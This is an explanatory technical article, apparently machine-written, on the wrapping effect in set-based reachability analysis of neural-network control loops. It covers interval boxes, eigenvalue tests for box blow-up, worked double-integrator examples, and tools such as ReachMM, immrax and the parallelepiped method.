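# The Wrapping Effect in Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops

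## What the wrapping effect is and where it enters a neural feedback loop

The wrapping effect is an error that builds up when a program tracks a moving set of states by replacing it, at every time step, with a somewhat larger set of a fixed simple shape, usually a box. The next step moves and stretches the surplus along with the true set, then adds more. After enough steps, the computed set can be enormous even while the true set is shrinking. Numerical analysts ran into this in the 1960s, when they first tried to compute guaranteed error bounds for solutions of differential equations. The problem has returned with neural networks that control physical machines, because proving such a machine safe usually involves the same kind of step-by-step set computation.

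### The loop and its reachable sets

A neural feedback loop consists of a plant, which is the physical system under control (a quadrotor, say), and a neural network that steers it. The plant has a state $x$, a vector of positions, velocities and the like. At each step $k$ the network $N$ takes in the state and computes a control input $u$, and the plant moves on:

$$x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), \qquad u(k) = N(x(k)).$$

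*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) deals mainly with linear plants, $x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + c$ plus bounded noise, so nearly all the difficulty comes from the network. Other plants are described by an ordinary differential equation (ODE), $\dot{x} = f(x,u)$. In *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021), the network samples the state at times $0, \tau, 2\tau$ and so on, and the control input stays constant between samples. The interval from one sample to the next is a control step.

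Nobody knows the starting state exactly, so the analysis starts from a set $\mathcal{X}_0$ of possible ones. The reachable set $\mathcal{R}_k$ contains every state the loop can be in at step $k$:

$$\mathcal{R}_0 = \mathcal{X}_0, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{k+1} = \{\, f(x, N(x)) : x \in \mathcal{R}_k \,\}.$$

Simulation can only sample this set, and computing it exactly is rarely feasible. For a piecewise-linear plant and a network of ReLU units (a ReLU outputs $\max(0,z)$), the exact set is a union of convex polytopes, but their number can grow exponentially with the size of the network. For general nonlinear ODEs, Schilling and colleagues point out that whether a given state is reachable is undecidable. Verifiers therefore compute an enclosure, a set $\hat{\mathcal{X}}_k$ guaranteed to contain $\mathcal{R}_k$.

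If no enclosure touches the unsafe states, no trajectory of the loop does either, and if the last enclosure lies inside the goal region, every trajectory ends there. If an enclosure partly overlaps the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of surplus states that the loop never visits. An enclosure that lies wholly inside the unsafe region does prove the loop unsafe, but this rarely happens. A loose enclosure can prevent a proof of safety, but it cannot produce a false one. However tight the enclosures are, the proof covers only a finite number of steps and applies to the equations, not the machine. For an ODE plant, enclosures at the sampling times leave the motion between them unchecked, which is why Schilling and colleagues enclose the states over whole time intervals.

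### Boxes, hulls, linear maps and sums

A box is a product of intervals, so its sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. The box $[-1,1]\times[2,6]$ has centre $(0,4)$ and radius $(1,2)$, where the radius is the vector of half-widths. Describing a box in $n$ dimensions takes only $2n$ numbers.

The interval hull of a set is the smallest box that contains it. The triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(1,3)$ has area 2.5, while its hull, $[0,2]\times[0,3]$, has area 6, so more than half of the hull lies outside the triangle.

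A linear map of a set applies one matrix to every point. The matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ shifts each point horizontally by its $y$-coordinate, so it turns the square $[-1,1]\times[-1,1]$ into a parallelogram with corners $(2,1)$, $(0,1)$, $(-2,-1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The parallelogram still has area 4, but the smallest axis-aligned box containing it, $[-2,2]\times[-1,1]$, has area 8.

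The Minkowski sum $\mathcal{X}\oplus\mathcal{Y}$ collects every $x+y$ with $x$ from one set and $y$ from the other. Adding the segment from $(-1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$ to the square $[-1,1]^2$ stretches it along the diagonal into a hexagon with corners $(-2,-2)$, $(0,-2)$, $(2,0)$, $(2,2)$, $(0,2)$ and $(-2,0)$. The sum pairs every $x$ with every $y$, which is right for a state and an unrelated disturbance but wrong for a state and the control input that the network computed from it.

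### The generic procedure

Most verifiers for neural feedback loops build on a short loop. The comments mark where the verifier encloses a set in a simpler shape.

```
X_0 := simple set containing every initial state       # simplify
for k = 0, 1, ..., K-1:
    U_k := simple set containing N(x) for all x in X_k     # simplify
    Y_k := set containing f(x,u) for all x in X_k, u in U_k
    X_(k+1) := simple set containing Y_k                   # simplify
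```

Soundness follows by induction. If `X_k` contains every reachable state at step $k$, then `U_k` contains every control input the network can issue at that step, `Y_k` contains every successor, and `X_(k+1)` contains `Y_k`. The wrapping effect arises because the procedure does not distinguish the reachable states in `X_k` from the unreachable ones, so it propagates both through the network and the plant.

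Real tools simplify sets in more places than the comments in the listing mark. If the network verifier and the plant solver use different kinds of set, every control step needs a conversion in each direction. Schilling and colleagues describe this for tools that use Taylor models (polynomials with an error interval attached) for the plant and zonotopes (polytopes built by adding up line segments) for the network. In general, neither converts exactly into the other. An ODE solver may also take many small steps inside one control step and re-enclose its set after each. A verifier that sends a box through the network layer by layer puts the result back into a box at every layer, so sets can be simplified repeatedly even within the line that computes `U_k`.

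### One rotated square

Suppose the plant and the network together rotate the state by 45 degrees about the origin at each step, and the initial set is the square $[-1,1]\times[-1,1]$. After one step, the reachable set is a square with the same area, standing on a corner, with corners at $(\pm\sqrt2, 0)$ and $(0,\pm\sqrt2)$. Its interval hull is $[-\sqrt2,\sqrt2]\times[-\sqrt2,\sqrt2]$, which has twice the area, and the four triangles at the corners of this box contain no reachable state.

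A single hull of this kind does little harm if a verifier only compares the box with an obstacle and carries the tilted square itself forward, because the surplus does not enter the next step. Wrapping occurs when the box becomes the next input. If the box is rotated by another 45 degrees and the hull is taken again, the computed set is $[-2,2]\times[-2,2]$, while the reachable set is the original square again. Each hull was the smallest box possible, so a better box routine would not have helped.

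Shorter time steps do not remove the wrapping effect. In *Consistency Techniques in Ordinary Differential Equations*, Deville, Janssen and Van Hentenryck (1998) give the classical example of the system $u_1' = u_2$, $u_2' = -u_1$, whose solutions are circles, started from the box $[-0.1,0.1]\times[0.9,1.1]$. A shorter step rotates the box less and so adds less surplus each time, but it also requires more boxes, and the width grows exponentially even as the step size goes to zero.

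### How Moore found it

That example comes from the American mathematician Ramon Moore's 1966 book *Interval Analysis*. Eldon Hansen and Bill Walster write in his obituary, *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)* (2016), that Moore conceived of interval analysis in 1958 at Lockheed's research laboratories in Palo Alto, and that his first practical general-purpose interval program solved ordinary differential equations. The idea was to compute with intervals instead of numbers and round the endpoints outward, so that the computer itself produces guaranteed bounds.

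This worked very well over short ranges. Moore (1968), in *Practical aspects of interval computation*, reports intervals only a few units wide in the last decimal place. Over long ranges the bounds grew too fast, and he traced the growth to the geometry. Solutions that start in a rectangle fill some other region, and the method then has to bound that region with a new rectangle parallel to the axes. If the region is a rigidly rotating rectangle, the bound can become arbitrarily wide.

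Moore's remedy was to let the coordinate axes move with the solutions. In the first program that did so, the bounds grew faster than before because of a separate error, which he called "loss of the identity of variables". The new formulas contained terms that should have cancelled, but once the program had replaced the symbols with intervals, it treated two intervals that stood for the same quantity as unrelated. Moore did the cancellations by hand and tried again on the circular equation. Between $x=3$ and $x=9$ the error bounds now grew by a factor of about 15, compared with 420 for the plain method. He also remarked that an automatic version would help in computing "reachable sets" for control problems, which is roughly how it is used today.

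### Four causes of growth

Moore's failed program is a good warning, because an enclosure's growth looks much the same whatever causes it. In a neural feedback loop, this growth can have four causes, which should be distinguished.

One cause of a growing enclosure is true expansion, in which the reachable set itself gets bigger and any sound enclosure must grow with it. Moore illustrates this with the recurrence $I_n = 1 - nI_{n-1}$. Starting from $I_0$ in $[0.63, 0.64]$, interval arithmetic gives $I_7$ in $[-39.6, 10.8]$, an interval of width 50.4. All of that width is true expansion, because step $n$ multiplies any uncertainty by $n$, and $0.01 \times 7! = 50.4$. Running the recurrence backwards divides the uncertainty at every step, so the intervals shrink. If a loop expands in this way, no choice of set representation will prevent the growth; the engineer needs a smaller initial set or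 a different controller.

Wrapping is the growth in the rotated-square example. It occurs only in two or more dimensions, because in one dimension a continuous function maps an interval to an interval, so enclosing the image in an interval adds no extra points.

Moore's other error, dependency loss, comes from treating related quantities as independent. The simplest example is $x - x$ for $x$ in $[-1,1]$, which interval arithmetic evaluates to $[-2,2]$ although the exact result is 0. Dependency loss can occur in one dimension, where there is no wrapping. Deville and colleagues enclose the solutions of $u' = -u$ from the interval $[-1,1]$ with a plain interval Taylor method of order 4 and step 0.5. At time 4 the true set has shrunk to about $\pm 0.018$, but the computed set has grown to about $\pm 54.6$. The Taylor formula for one step of length $h$ is $u - hu + \tfrac{h^2}{2}u - \dots$, and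 its terms partly cancel. Interval arithmetic evaluates the terms separately and adds their widths, so each step multiplies the width by roughly $e^{0.5}\approx 1.65$ instead of the true factor $e^{-0.5}\approx 0.61$. A variant that keeps the cancellation by, in effect, evaluating the formula point by point ends at $\pm 0.01844$.

The generic procedure inherently causes dependency loss because it allows any control input in `U_k` to occur at any state in `X_k`. Suppose the plant is $x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k)$ and the network computes $u = -0.5x$. The loop halves the state at every step. From $[-1,1]$, however, the control set is $[-0.5,0.5]$, and adding the two sets independently gives $[-1.5,1.5]$, so the enclosure grows even though the loop contracts. Everett and colleagues reject this procedure as excessively conservative, since outside pathological cases the network would not apply both of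 its extreme outputs at every state. They instead bound $u$ as a function of $x$. Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, make the same criticism of enclosing the plant's term and the control term separately and then taking their Minkowski sum.

Relaxation error comes from the network itself, because verifiers rarely work with $N$ exactly. The method that Everett and colleagues build on replaces each activation function with two straight lines, one above it and one below, that are valid over the range of inputs the unit can receive. For a ReLU with inputs in $[-1,1]$, the upper line is $(z+1)/2$, so at $z=0$ the line allows 0.5 even though the unit outputs 0. If the inputs are in $[0.2,1]$ instead, the ReLU equals $z$ and there is no relaxation error.

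So relaxation error depends on the size of the set, which makes the causes hard to separate in practice. Wrapping widens `X_k`, and the lines fit the network less closely over the wider set. This widens the control set, and the plant carries the added width forward to the next step. A little wrapping can therefore cause a lot of relaxation error. Everett and colleagues see the same sensitivity at the start of the computation, where a large initial set loosens the bounds on the network, so they split the initial set into pieces.

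The border between wrapping and dependency loss is partly a convention, because putting a tilted square in a box also discards the relation between its two coordinates. It is useful to distinguish them by where the loss happens. Wrapping discards the shape of the set as it passes from one step to the next, whereas dependency loss occurs when evaluating a formula, such as the sum of a state and its own control input, and can be severe within a single step.

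### Two uses of the term

Papers on neural network verification often use "wrapping effect" for all of this. Entesari and Fazlyab apply it to over-approximation error that accumulates over time, whatever its source. Schilling and colleagues apply it to the error that accumulates as conversions between set types lose dependencies. Both cite a 1993 paper by Arnold Neumaier. Deville and colleagues, writing about differential equations, use the term only for the error from enclosing a non-box region in a box.

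The broad use of "wrapping" is acceptable for describing the symptom, but it doesn't identify the cause, since a set representation that eliminates wrapping may not reduce the error from a loose relaxation of the network. Entesari and Fazlyab draw a similar distinction between "shape mismatch error", which arises when the chosen shape fits the reachable set badly, and "propagation error", which comes from the relaxations used to push a set through the loop. In the narrower and preferable sense, wrapping is growth caused by replacing the transformed set at each step with a larger set of a fixed simple shape. It can occur with boxes and also with polytopes whose face directions are fixed.

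## Predicting whether plain boxes will blow up

Boxes need the least memory and computation of any enclosure, so an engineer would like to know before running a verifier whether they will blow up. When the plant and the network together multiply the state by a fixed matrix, the eigenvalues of two matrices determine whether they will.

### The test

Suppose each step of the loop multiplies the state by a matrix $M$, so that $x(k+1) = Mx(k)$. Each state in a box with centre $c$ and radius $r$ has the form $c + d$, where $|d_j| \le r_j$. The matrix maps this state to $Mc + Md$, and the $i$-th coordinate of $Md$ is $\sum_j M_{ij} d_j$. The largest value of this sum is $\sum_j |M_{ij}| r_j$, reached when each $d_j$ is $r_j$ or $-r_j$, matching the sign of $M_{ij}$. The interval hull of the image therefore has radius $|M|r$, where $|M|$ is $M$ with each entry replaced by its absolute value.

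Each row of $M$ reaches its maximum at some corner of the box, but two rows may need different corners. In that case no state in the box maps to the corner of the hull where both coordinates are at their maximum, and this empty corner is the surplus. Over $k$ steps from a box of radius $r_0$, the two radii are

$$|M|^k r_0 \ \text{ (re-boxed at every step)}, \qquad |M^k|\, r_0 \ \text{ (hull of the true set)}.$$

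The only difference is that the left side takes absolute values before the matrices are multiplied and the right side takes them after, so positive and negative products can cancel only on the right. In the long run, the true set grows or shrinks by a factor of $\rho(M)$ per step, where $\rho$ is the spectral radius, and the boxes by a factor of $\rho(|M|)$, which is never smaller. If $\rho(M) < 1 < \rho(|M|)$, the loop is stable but its boxes diverge.

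Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, makes the same comparison for balls in any norm. Their radii grow like $\|M\|^k$, while the true set grows at most like $\|M^k\|$. He notes that the balls' growth can be unrelated to the stability of the system.

A small digital filter gives an idea of the scale. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, takes $x_n = 1.8x_{n-1} - 0.9x_{n-2}$ plus a bounded input, which in matrix form has

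$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -0.9 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \rho(M) \approx 0.949, \qquad \rho(|M|) \approx 2.208.$$

In simulation the output settles around 14. In interval arithmetic, a single minus sign makes its width grow to 117 after 10 steps, about 320,000 after 20 and about $10^{33}$ after 100. Revol credits Lohner's *On the Ubiquity of the Wrapping Effect* (2001) with recognising this kind of iteration as the pattern behind wrapping in many computations, including ODE solvers and difference equations.

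If a disturbance can push the state anywhere in a box of radius $w$ at each step, the recurrence becomes $r_{k+1} = |M|r_k + w$. If $\rho(|M|) < 1$, the boxes settle at a size that does not depend on the starting box. If $\rho(|M|) > 1$, their widths diverge. For $\rho(|M|) = 1$, Revol cites a result by Arndt and Mayer that gives the exact conditions for the iteration to have a fixed box. Any such box has a nonzero width, so the enclosure does not shrink to a point even when the true set does.

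### A rotation and a shear

The matrix that rotates the plane by an angle $\theta$ has entries $\pm\cos\theta$ and $\pm\sin\theta$, so re-boxing a rotated square multiplies its width by $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) gives this factor for Moore's circular example. At 45 degrees it is $\sqrt2$. After eight such steps, the true square has made a full turn and is back where it started, but the computed box is $(\sqrt2)^8 = 16$ times as wide.

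Smaller steps make matters worse. With $n$ equal steps per turn the width grows by

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi}{n} + \sin\tfrac{2\pi}{n}\right)^n,$$

which is about 42 for steps of 30 degrees, 199 for 10 degrees and 480 for 1 degree. For small $\theta$ the logarithm of $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$ is close to $\theta - \theta^2$, so the $n$ steps together contribute about $2\pi - 4\pi^2/n$, and the factor per turn tends to $e^{2\pi} \approx 535$. Moore's measured factor of 420 over an interval of length 6 fits this: if his equation turned one radian per unit, as the classical example does, the limit predicts $e^6 \approx 403$. The one lucky step size is 90 degrees, which maps the square onto itself.

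This also holds for boxes with unequal sides. In the lecture slides *Validated simulation of ODEs*, Alexandre dit Sandretto (2020) starts the same equation from $[-1,1]\times[10,11]$ and encloses the solution set in a box every 45 degrees. After half a turn, the true set is again 2 wide and 1 high, but applying $|M|$ four times to the initial radius $(1, 0.5)$ gives $(3,3)$, a box 6 wide and 6 high.

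The shear $S = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ behaves differently at first. It has no negative entries, so $|S|^k = S^k$, and the re-boxed set has the same widths as the true one. Starting from the square of radius $(1,1)$, both have radius $(1+k, 1)$ after $k$ steps. The box still contains empty space, since the true parallelogram keeps its area of 4 while the box has an area of $4(1+k)$. This space doesn't widen later boxes as long as every later step also applies $S$, because $S$ never moves an empty corner further out along either axis than the furthest real state.

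The empty corners matter when the inverse shear $\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ follows. Five shears and then five inverse shears return the true set to the original square. But the box has radius $(6,1)$ after the fifth shear, and each inverse shear adds 1 to the radius's first coordinate instead of subtracting 1, so the computed radius ends at $(11,1)$.

### The running example

Shears turn up constantly in control problems, because a position changes by the velocity. The plant here is a double integrator, a mass whose acceleration is the control input, with position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$:

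$$x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Let the controller be a ReLU network whose output equals $u = -0.5x_1 - x_2$ on the sets in question. A ReLU network is affine wherever none of its units switches on or off, so this is realistic for small sets, and it takes relaxation error out of the picture. With $K = (-0.5, -1)$, the loop as a whole multiplies the state by

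$$M = A + BK = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-0.25&-0.5\\-0.5&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.5\\-0.5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - 0.75\lambda + 0.25 = 0$. They are complex with absolute value $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$, so the true set shrinks by half per step in the long run.

If the verifier uses $M$ but encloses the result in a box at each step, the relevant matrix is $|M| = \begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$. Its characteristic equation is $\lambda^2 - 0.75\lambda - 0.25 = 0$, with solutions $1$ and $-0.25$. The rate is therefore 1.0, so the boxes never shrink to zero. For example, a box of radius $(2,1)$ keeps that radius at every step, since $0.75\cdot 2 + 0.5\cdot 1 = 2$ and $0.5 \cdot 2 = 1$.

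The generic procedure does worse still, because it boxes the control separately. On a box of radius $r$ the control has radius $|K|r$, and adding it to the plant's own term as if the two were unrelated gives

$$|A| + |B||K| = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.25&1.5\\0.5&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - 3.25\lambda + 1.75 = 0$, and the larger one is about 2.57. The three computations below start from the square of radius $(1,1)$.

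| Step | Hull of the true set | Re-boxed with $M$ | Control boxed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.25, 0.50) | (1.25, 0.50) | (2.75, 2.50) |
| 2 | (0.69, 0.63) | (1.19, 0.63) | (7.19, 6.38) |
| 3 | (0.20, 0.34) | (1.20, 0.59) | (18.5, 16.3) |
| 5 | (0.065, 0.033) | (1.20, 0.60) | (123, 108) |
| 10 | (0.0027, 0.0015) | (1.20, 0.60) | (13,700, 12,100) |

(The last column extends the affine formula well past the region where a real network would follow it.)

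Wrapping causes the gap between 0.5 and 1.0. It first appears at step 2, where it affects only one matrix entry. The initial position affects the position two steps later directly, with weight $0.75 \cdot 0.75 = 0.5625$, and through the velocity, with weight $0.5\cdot(-0.5) = -0.25$. The true effect is their sum, 0.3125. The intermediate box drops the relation between position and velocity, so the magnitudes of the two weights add up to 0.8125 instead of partly cancelling.

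The gap between 1.0 and 2.57 is dependency loss, which is already present at step 1. Wherever an entry of $A$ and the matching entry of $BK$ have opposite signs, treating them as unrelated adds twice the smaller of the two magnitudes. The loss is largest for the velocity, which the controller cancels completely ($1 - 1 = 0$), whereas the separate boxes give $1 + 1 = 2$. A stabilising controller works by producing such cancellations, so this loss tends to be worst for effective controllers.

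A more precise set representation would not help here unless the verifier also tracked how the control depends on the state. In this example $A$ and $B$ have no negative entries and both coefficients in $K$ have the same sign, so once the control is treated as independent of the state, no cancellations remain for a box to lose. A verifier that propagated the exact polytope but still added the control set independently would get exactly the widths in the last column.

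By contrast, the verifier can control wrapping by boxing less often. One of the methods that Revol compares computes only every $k$-th iterate, with $k$ large enough that $\rho(|M^k|) < 1$. Such a $k$ exists for every stable $M$. Here $k = 2$ is enough, because $\rho(|M^2|) \approx 0.66$, a factor of about 0.81 per step. With $k = 3$, the factor falls to about 0.66 per step. For a neural network, however, the verifier must then bound several applications of the network at once.

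At a rate of exactly 1.0, a disturbance at every step can make the boxes grow without bound. With a disturbance of radius $(0.01, 0.01)$, the boxes' radius grows by about $(0.012, 0.006)$ per step, while the true set's steady radius stays below $(0.04, 0.03)$.

### When boxes are good enough

If every entry of $M$ is nonnegative, nothing can cancel when taking powers, so $|M|^k = |M^k|$ and the widths are exact at every step. The same holds if flipping the sign of some coordinates makes every entry nonnegative. In the running example, the uncontrolled plant has this property, but the closed loop loses it because feedback introduces the negative entry.

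A triangular $M$ is nearly as good. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so $M$ and $|M|$ have the same spectral radius. Boxes may be too wide by a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps, but not exponentially.

Otherwise the loop has to contract strongly enough to offset the growth from wrapping. This happens exactly when $\rho(|M|) < 1$, or equivalently when some box maps strictly into itself, meaning that its radius vector $v$ has positive entries and satisfies $|M|v < v$ in every coordinate. For a loop that rotates by 45 degrees and scales by a factor $s$ at each step, the condition is $s < 1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$. A loop that rotates by 45 degrees and shrinks by 20 per cent per step is therefore stable, but its boxes grow by 13 per cent per step.

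Rescaling a coordinate, for example from metres to millimetres, leaves $\rho(|M|)$ unchanged. Switching to coordinates that mix the old ones can lower it. In one such pair of coordinates for the running example, $M$ is a rotation by 41 degrees scaled by 0.5, and $\rho(|M|)$ is 0.71, so boxes shrink.

Plain boxes can also work over short horizons. At a growth rate of 1.13 per step, they take nearly 20 steps to become ten times as wide, compared with between two and three steps at 2.57. If the plant is nonlinear or the network's units switch, $M$ changes from step to step and the box widths grow according to the product $|M_k|\cdots|M_1|$, so the test at a single operating point is only an estimate.

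### Intervals in continuous time

Some verifiers for neural feedback loops use boxes because they are fast to compute. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) treats plants of the form $\dot x = f(x,u)$ and tracks the lower and upper corners of a box, $\underline{x}(t)$ and $\overline{x}(t)$. A trajectory can leave the box only through a face, so it is enough that the lower bound on coordinate $i$ has a rate of change at most the smallest value of $f_i$ on the face where $x_i = \underline{x}_i$, and the upper bound has a rate at least the largest value on the opposite face. These rules define a differential equation with $2n$ coordinates, called the embedding system. A single solution of it encloses every trajectory of the loop that starts in the initial box.

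The method belongs to the theory of mixed monotone systems. It splits $f$ into a part that increases with the other coordinates and a part that decreases with them, so the extreme values of $f$ on a face of the box are easy to bound.

For a linear loop $\dot x = Mx$, subtracting the lower bound from the upper one gives the radius:

$$\dot r_i = M_{ii}\, r_i + \sum_{j \ne i} |M_{ij}|\, r_j.$$

This is the continuous-time version of the test. It is less pessimistic than the discrete version because the diagonal entries keep their signs, so a coordinate's damping of itself counts in full. They can keep their signs because the coordinate $x_i$ has a known value on a face. All the other entries still lose their signs. For the rotation $\dot x_1 = x_2$, $\dot x_2 = -x_1$, the formula gives $\dot r_1 = r_2$ and $\dot r_2 = r_1$, so a square grows like $e^t$, or by a factor of about 535 per turn.

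The boxes have exact widths when the loop is monotone, meaning that raising one coordinate never lowers the rate of change of another. The two corners then follow real trajectories. In other cases, even perfect interval arithmetic leaves excess width. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan), the journal successor to the 2023 paper, proves that bounding $f$ exactly on each face gives the tightest boxes any embedding system can give. It adds that the error may still be proportional to the size of the initial set. Because exact bounds on $f$ remove the dependency loss, the remaining error is wrapping.

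### Putting the network into the boxes

The network's bounds come from CROWN, a widely used method that encloses a network's output between two affine functions of its input. Where the verifier inserts these functions determines how much dependency is preserved. The 2023 paper compares three options. The first and fastest evaluates the control range over the whole box. The second runs CROWN once per step and evaluates the resulting affine functions on each face. The third reruns CROWN on every face. For ReLU networks, the third option's box lies inside the second's, which lies inside the first's. On a four-state vehicle model, Jafarpour and colleagues found the second option almost as tight as the third and about as fast as the first.

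The journal paper goes a step further and combines the affine bounds with the plant's derivatives before it takes any absolute values. A linear example makes the difference visible. The plant is $\dot x = Ax + Bu$ with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}-2&1\\1&-2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad u = -3x_1 - 3x_2,$$

and the task is to find boxes of radius $(\xi_1, \xi_2)$ that no trajectory leaves. The plant is stable by itself and the controller makes it converge faster. Yet if any control from the box's range may occur at any state, no such box exists. At the state $(0,\xi_2)$ the procedure allows the control $3\xi_2$, which belongs to the opposite side of the box, and the state moves outwards at the speed $-2\xi_2 + 3\xi_2 = \xi_2$.

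Evaluating the control face by face certifies all boxes with $\tfrac12 \le \xi_1/\xi_2 \le \tfrac54$. On the face $x_2 = \xi_2$, the controller's response to $x_2$ is now exact, but the bound still adds the magnitudes of the plant's coefficient on $x_1$, $+1$, and the controller's, $-3$, to get 4. Combining the coefficients before taking the absolute value gives $|1-3| = 2$, which widens the certified range to $\tfrac12 \le \xi_1/\xi_2 \le \tfrac52$. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that, for linear plants, the combined version is never looser than the face-by-face one.

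There is no such guarantee for nonlinear plants. On a bicycle model, the combined version gave tighter enclosures than the other over short horizons but looser ones over longer horizons. The reported explanation is that the bounds on the plant's derivatives loosened as the boxes grew. Intersecting the two enclosures helped, as did widening the variables one at a time when computing the derivatives. Holding the control constant between samples also makes the combined version less accurate, because the control is computed from an earlier state than the one it acts on, and the verifier has to bound the difference.

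The approach is reportedly fast in high dimensions. Jafarpour and colleagues analysed a platoon of vehicles in which a network steers the leader and conventional controllers make the others follow. They compared their tool, ReachMM, with POLAR and JuliaReach, which use polynomial enclosures. With 50 vehicles and 200 state variables, the face-by-face version of ReachMM took 2.4 seconds, the combined version 46 seconds and POLAR about 71 minutes. JuliaReach failed with 20 or more vehicles. ReachMM was faster even though the other two tools had an easier problem, without the disturbances and the limit on acceleration. But the run covered only 1.5 time units, so it gives little evidence about whether the boxes would blow up later.

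On problems from the ARCH-COMP verification competition, the results are more mixed. ReachMM verified three of them. It took 0.40 seconds to verify adaptive cruise control over a 5-second horizon, against 1.4 for POLAR and 0.26 for JuliaReach. Spacecraft docking over 40 seconds took it 0.24 seconds, against 44 for POLAR, so plain boxes can work over a long horizon if the growth rate is low. TORA, an oscillating mechanical system, took it 5.6 seconds, against 0.14 for POLAR, and it succeeded only with two extra variables, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, whose bounds cut the corners off the boxes. It could not verify the competition's other benchmarks. The paper attributes this to long horizons and the build-up of surplus, as the test would lead one to expect.

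### Splitting the box, and immrax

Interval methods usually reduce this error by splitting the initial box and following the pieces separately. For a linear loop, using $p$ pieces along each axis divides the surplus in the overall radius, $(|M|^k - |M^k|)\,r_0$, by $p$. The surplus's growth rate is still $\rho(|M|)$, so keeping the surplus constant for one more step means multiplying $p$ by $\rho(|M|)$, and the number of boxes is $p^n$. Splitting works well in two dimensions over a few steps. Jafarpour and colleagues tested it for five steps on the double integrator of the running example, with a trained network. Their adaptive splitting reached a final area of 0.0099 in 1.8 seconds, and the method of Everett and colleagues with 16 uniform pieces reached 0.010 in 3.1 seconds.

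The pieces can be computed independently, which suits graphics processors. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024) rebuilt the method in JAX, a numerical framework that compiles Python functions and differentiates them automatically. Their toolbox, *immrax*, takes a function and returns an interval version of it. The simplest transformation replaces every elementary operation with its interval counterpart. Another bounds the derivative matrix $J$ over the box and encloses $f(x)$ in $f(c) + J(x - c)$ for a chosen centre $c$, which keeps the cancellations between plant and controller that the simple version loses. Neither is always better. For $(x_1+x_2)^2$ on $[-0.1,0.1]^2$, the simple version gives the exact range $[0,0.04]$, while the derivative version gives $[-0.08,0.08]$.

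Because JAX can differentiate through the whole computation, a designer can also compute how the final width changes with the controller's parameters and adjust those parameters to reduce the width. Harapanahalli and colleagues use this method to optimise a controller for a swinging pendulum.

The guarantee has two gaps in practice. Harapanahalli and colleagues note that immrax does not bound floating-point rounding errors. Moore's programs bounded them by rounding outward. The theorem behind the method also concerns the exact solution of the embedding system, but the experiments in the journal paper approximate that solution with Euler steps, and the theorem does not cover the resulting error.

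## Moving the coordinate axes with the set

Moore's remedy, letting the axes move with the solutions, amounts to storing three things instead of a box: a centre $c_k$, a square matrix $B_k$ and a radius $r_k$. Together they describe the set

$$\hat{\mathcal{X}}_k = \{\, c_k + B_k y : |y_i| \le (r_k)_i \,\}.$$

The columns of $B_k$ are the directions of the set's edges. The set is a parallelogram in the plane and a parallelepiped in higher dimensions. When $B_k = I$, it is an axis-aligned box.

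Suppose a step multiplies the state by $M$ and adds an error from a box of radius $w$, which may hold a disturbance, rounding errors or the error of an ODE solver. The verifier picks a new matrix $B_{k+1}$ and rewrites the image in the new coordinates. The smallest box that works there has radius

$$r_{k+1} = |B_{k+1}^{-1} M B_k|\, r_k + |B_{k+1}^{-1}|\, w.$$

*On the Blunting Method in Verified Integration of ODEs* (Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher, 2016) uses this form to compare several ODE solvers that differ only in how they choose $B_{k+1}$. The choice is a compromise, because axes that suit the old set (the first term) may suit the new error box (the second term) very badly.

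### The parallelepiped method

The parallelepiped method fits the axes entirely to the old set by setting $B_{k+1} = MB_k$:

```
c_0, r_0 := centre and radius of the initial box;  B_0 := I
for k = 0, 1, ...:
    c_(k+1) := M c_k + centre of the error box
    B_(k+1) := M B_k
    r_(k+1) := r_k + |inverse of B_(k+1)| w
```

The matrix in front of $r_k$ is now the identity, so the stored set is exact when there are no errors. The method wraps only the error box, which in an ODE solver is usually tiny compared with the set. This works well for the rotating square.

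A repeated shear shows the weakness. After $k$ steps with $S = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, the matrix and its inverse are

$$B_k = \begin{pmatrix}1&k\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_k^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-k\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns $(1,0)$ and $(k,1)$ become nearly parallel as $k$ grows, and at $k=10$ the angle between them is under 6 degrees. A parallelogram this thin has to be very long to cover a small square. An error box of radius $(\epsilon,\epsilon)$ needs radius $((1+k)\epsilon, \epsilon)$ in the slanted coordinates, so the parallelogram extends $(1+2k)\epsilon$ to either side, or $21\epsilon$ at $k=10$.

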